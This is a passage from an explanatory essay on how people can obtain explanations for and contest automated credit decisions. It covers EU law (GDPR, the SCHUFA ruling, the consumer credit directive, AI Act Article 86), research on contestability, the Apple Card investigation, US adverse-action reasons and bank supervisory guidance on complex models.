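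### Credit agencies, loan officers and newer EU laws

These GDPR rights apply to decisions that a company makes solely by automated means. In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. SCHUFA, the German credit agency in the case, had argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. That division could have left a gap in these rights, because the banks did not know how SCHUFA calculated the scores.

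A loan officer who treats the score as one of several considerations and often departs from it may still fall outside the rule. The EU's new consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023), covers more of these cases. According to a European Parliament summary, consumers whose creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing can obtain human intervention and request a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks. A lender that used the example score would have to provide this explanation on request, even if a loan officer made the final decision.

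Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a broader right. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it may add little to the directive for consumer loans.

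The current status of Article 86 is unclear. Its application date was 2 August 2026. A set of amendments known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), and postponed other parts of the Act. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* leaves the date for Article 86 unchanged but moves three sections on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. The law firm Cobalt says these uses include creditworthiness assessment.

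The amended dates do not settle whether Article 86 already applies to credit decisions, because one of the postponed sections contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk. An applicant could argue that it does apply because Annex III lists credit assessment. The lender could reply that no credit model is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. The Council of the EU (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, a reason that concerns developers' obligations more than an applicant's right to an explanation.

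### Changing a decision and showing that it was wrong

The CJEU wants explanations to help people contest decisions. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the usual methods mostly help with recourse, where the applicant accepts the refusal and learns how to get a different decision next time. An example is "Close your other loan and we will approve you." An applicant who contests the refusal claims that the lender should have approved the loan in the first place.

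A lender's decision can be wrong in two senses. It is normatively incorrect if it does not match the outcome the lender cares about, for example if the lender refuses someone who would have repaid. It is epistemically incorrect if it does not follow from applying the lender's own threshold to the true probability of that outcome, given the person's recorded features. Suppose the lender's threshold for approval is a 95% probability of repayment. Refusing someone whose true probability is 97% is epistemically incorrect, even if that person would later have defaulted. If the true probability is 93%, the refusal is epistemically correct even if the person would have repaid.

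Freiesleben and colleagues then ask what an applicant can prove by combining an explanation with common sense. A counterfactual might describe an approved person who is almost identical to the applicant. If people this similar should get the same decision, one of the two decisions must be wrong, but it could be the other person's approval. Every threshold also separates nearly identical people, so many applicants who narrowly miss it could make the same complaint.

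A LIME explanation might show that a higher income lowers the predicted probability of repayment. If income should never count against anyone, some of the model's estimates for similar applicants must be wrong, provided that LIME's linear formula fits the model well enough. For this to follow, the formula's average squared error must be smaller than the variance of income's contribution to it. If the formula subtracts 0.2 percentage points per thousand of income, and incomes in the neighbourhood have a standard deviation of 10 thousand, the typical error must be below 2 percentage points. Even then, every decision could be right, because the mistaken estimates might all be on the correct side of the decision threshold.

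Common sense can also be wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a lender may have good legal reasons to refuse a 17-year-old and approve an 18-year-old, and that very high incomes sometimes come from unstable self-employment.

### Three grounds for reversing a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should persuade a lender by its own standards.

**Conflicting models.** Suppose the lender's procedure could have produced ten equally good models, of which six refuse the applicant and four approve. If approval is correct, six of the ten are wrong. If refusal is correct, four are wrong. A model drawn at random is therefore wrong about this person with a probability of at least 40%. In general, the bound is the smaller of the two shares:

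P(wrong decision) ≥ min(share of models that approve, share that refuse)

This bound cannot exceed 50%, so it cannot show that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. It is also only 10% when nine of the ten models would approve the applicant and the lender happened to choose the tenth, although that applicant seems to have a stronger complaint than one on whom the models split evenly. Conflicting models seem a good reason to have a person review the case, but a weaker reason to reverse the decision.

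An applicant can challenge a decision by showing that the data were wrong. If the late payment on their record belongs to someone with the same name, the correct score is 30 and the lender should approve the loan. This argument assumes that the model gives the right decision when the data are right, which a lender that relies on the model can hardly deny. To find out whether an error affected the decision, applicants need to see their recorded data and try a limited number of alternative inputs.

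People may challenge a result with evidence the model did not use. A student flagged by cheating-detection software might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. A refused loan applicant might show that a late payment resulted from a fault at the bank. The lender usually has no model that includes such evidence, so someone has to judge how much it changes the probability of repayment.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this last ground with a theorem that decisions based on more evidence are, on average, wrong no more often than decisions based on less. This is true if the lender approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay. With a stricter threshold, more evidence can increase the number of wrong decisions.

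Suppose the lender requires a probability of repayment above 90%. It has 200 applicants who all appear to have a probability of 92%, but more evidence would show that the probability is 96% for 100 of them and 88% for the other 100.

| | Defaults among approved applicants | Refused applicants who would have repaid | Wrong decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the evidence | 16 | 0 | 16 |
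| With the evidence | 4 | 88 | 92 |

The lender still benefits from the evidence. If it earns 1 from each repaid loan and loses 9 on each default, its expected profit rises from 40 to 60. Lenders therefore have good reason to consider more evidence, but applicants as a group may not receive fewer wrong refusals. An individual who contests a refusal avoids this problem by submitting only favourable evidence, though the lender will take that selection into account when judging it.

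EU law supports the three grounds to different degrees. The CJEU clearly recognises the right to check one's data, and the GDPR right to express a view gives applicants an opportunity to submit new evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that an explanation should arguably also disclose conflicting models, because they show how uncertain the decision is. The CJEU did not mention that idea in its judgment in CK's case.

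### When a counterfactual supports a complaint

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reach a less negative conclusion, partly because they set a lower standard. The information need only show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, rather than prove that the lender must reverse the decision.

A standard explanation can show that a decision was unacceptable even when it cannot show that the prediction was wrong. Discrimination is the strongest case. If a rejected job applicant learns that the employer would have offered an interview to an otherwise identical white applicant, that single counterfactual may be enough to contest the rejection, even if the model predicted job performance accurately. This limits the conclusion of Freiesleben and colleagues but does not contradict it, because they deliberately leave out ethical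 objections.

Applicants often need further evidence. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, was turned down for service jobs after he did badly on personality tests. To build his case, he had to show that a better test result would have changed the outcome, but he also had to show that his illness explained his poor result and did not affect his work.

In an invented medical example, a model predicts that a vegan patient is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that the prediction depends on his diet. Vegan diets can lead to iron deficiency, which causes fatigue. But this patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He learns from the counterfactual which part of his medical history to bring up, and the diagnosis then undermines the prediction. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, the explanation has helped him find evidence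 that the model did not use.

Huang and Grote agree that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to expose errors in the data. In their example, a bank refuses a mortgage because it has recorded the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would expose the error only if it included that ratio, whereas showing the applicant the record would always expose it.

An applicant who suspects discrimination may also need many counterfactuals. A model could reject a person if only their race or only their gender were different, but accept them if both were. Two yes-or-no characteristics give three combinations to test, and five give 31. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to provide can leave out the damaging ones. Huang and Grote therefore want applicants to choose the questions themselves, with help from a case worker who knows the subject and the model. They accept a limit on the number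 of questions because someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or infer private information.

Both papers recommend letting people query the model. This goes further than the CJEU's suggestion, which would let the company decide which changes to report.

A model with no input for gender may still score men and women differently. No number of queries about gender will reveal this difference, so someone has to compare the results of many applicants to detect it.

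### The Apple Card investigation

The New York State Department of Financial Services made such a comparison after complaints about the Apple Card, a credit card issued by Goldman Sachs. In November 2019 a software entrepreneur wrote that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Other couples reported similar differences, and many people concluded that the algorithm discriminated against women.

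In March 2021, the department reported that it had analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination. Men and women with similar credit characteristics generally received similar results. The bank could also identify the reasons for its decisions about the people who had complained, such as their credit scores, debts, incomes and missed payments. Some complainants had assumed that spouses who share finances must receive the same limit, but the bank assessed each person's own credit history.

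The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. The bank had reasons for its decisions but had not explained them to customers clearly enough to prevent suspicion of discrimination.

An explanation of each complainant's credit limit could not have shown whether the bank treated women as a group differently from men with similar credit histories. Whether or not it did, "Your limit is low because of your short credit history" could be true of every woman who complained. The department's comparison of women with similar men answered the question, but it took their credit histories as given. A woman who had mostly used cards in her husband's name might have a short history of her own, and comparing her with men who also have short histories would not count this as a disadvantage.

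### Reasons for credit refusals in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before the current debate about AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle applicants to the specific principal reasons for a refusal. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful. If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must be factors the system scored, even if the applicant cannot see how they relate to creditworthiness.

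That rule requires the lender to report drivers faithfully, but it requires less than the CJEU suggested, because the lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short or how long would have been enough.

The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the reasons. The lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who barely passed. It may also use the average of all applicants. In other words, the lender can choose the baseline, and the main reason can depend on that choice. In this invented example, the lender divides the refused applicant's score into the points for each part of the formula:

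| Part of the score | Refused applicant | Average of people who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 30 | 25 | 24 |
| Late payments | −10 | −6 | −2 |
| Other loan combined with late payments | −5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total | 15 | 19 | 21.5 |

The main reason given to the applicant depends on the baseline. Compared with people who barely passed, the applicant loses 5 points for the other loan and 4 for the late payment, so the loan is the main reason. If the baseline is all applicants, the late payment becomes the main reason, because it takes off 8 points and the loan 4.5. This lender can list both. A lender whose model has fifty features must leave most of them out, and the choice of baseline may determine which ones the applicant is told about.

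In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US federal regulator, said in a circular that a lender cannot justify vague or inaccurate reasons by saying that its model is too complex. It added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders who use them must be able to validate their accuracy. The circular was guidance, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B and does not depend on the circular.

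### Models that banks cannot fully explain

Bank supervisors also want to know whether a model could endanger the bank. In September 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute, which supports financial supervisors worldwide, reviewed guidance on managing this risk. At that time, the main US guidance was a 2011 document from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator. A 2021 OCC handbook had updated it for AI.

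Most of the reviewed guidance, which comes from five countries, does not mention explainability. It instead requires independent validators to check whether a model is conceptually sound, and senior managers to understand it well enough to challenge it. Under the 2011 US document, staff who use a model should be able to question its assumptions when the results make no sense. One question in the OCC handbook is whether a model's level of explainability is appropriate for its use.

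These requirements are hard to meet when a bank buys its model from another company. In a UK survey, half of the firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because of third-party models. For such models, the 2011 US guidance allows banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis and on comparisons with other models. But the central bank of the United Arab Emirates considers a third-party model unfit for use if the bank using it does not fully understand it.

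Post-hoc explanations do not remove the difficulty. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five limitations:

- An explanation may not represent the model's actual decision.
- A small change in the data can lead to a very different explanation.
- An explanation may not hold for a broader population.
- There is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete.
- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

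The experiments with planted shortcuts and correlated features support most of this list. But the list doesn't mention that an accurate and stable explanation may still be unable to answer the reader's question, as the mathematical proofs showed.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues doubt that supervisors should ban every model that falls short of their standards for explainability. They suggest allowing a complex model if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones and if the gap in explainability is limited. The bank would have to accept safeguards in return:

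- frequent tests of whether results stay stable and repeatable, some of them by outside parties
- continuous monitoring, better control of data and more human oversight
- automatic circuit breakers that stop the model in extreme situations
- for uses that could seriously harm the bank or its customers, readiness to stop using the model as soon as it shows a relevant fault

Supervisors are more cautious about models that determine how much capital a bank must hold against losses. They could restrict complex models to certain kinds of loans, or set a stricter output floor, which limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its requirements below the result of the standard method. The international floor is 72.5%. If the standard method puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at 100 million and the bank's model puts them at 60 million, the bank must use 72.5 million. With a floor of 85%, it would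 have to use 85 million. The floor limits the damage from a mistake in the model even if nobody can find it.

The proposal fits the evidence that testing reveals more about a model's performance than explanations do. Its weakest safeguard is probably human oversight, since clinicians followed biased advice even when they could see explanations of it. A bank would need to test whether its reviewers catch the model's errors before relying on their review as a safeguard.

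The safeguards also protect the bank better than they protect an individual applicant. A circuit breaker may stop a model that suddenly refuses everyone, but it will not detect a single refusal caused by another person's late payment. The CJEU does not accept complexity as an excuse for failing to explain an automated refusal. Even if a supervisor lets an EU lender use a model that its own validators cannot fully explain, the lender must still give the applicant an intelligible account of how it used their data.
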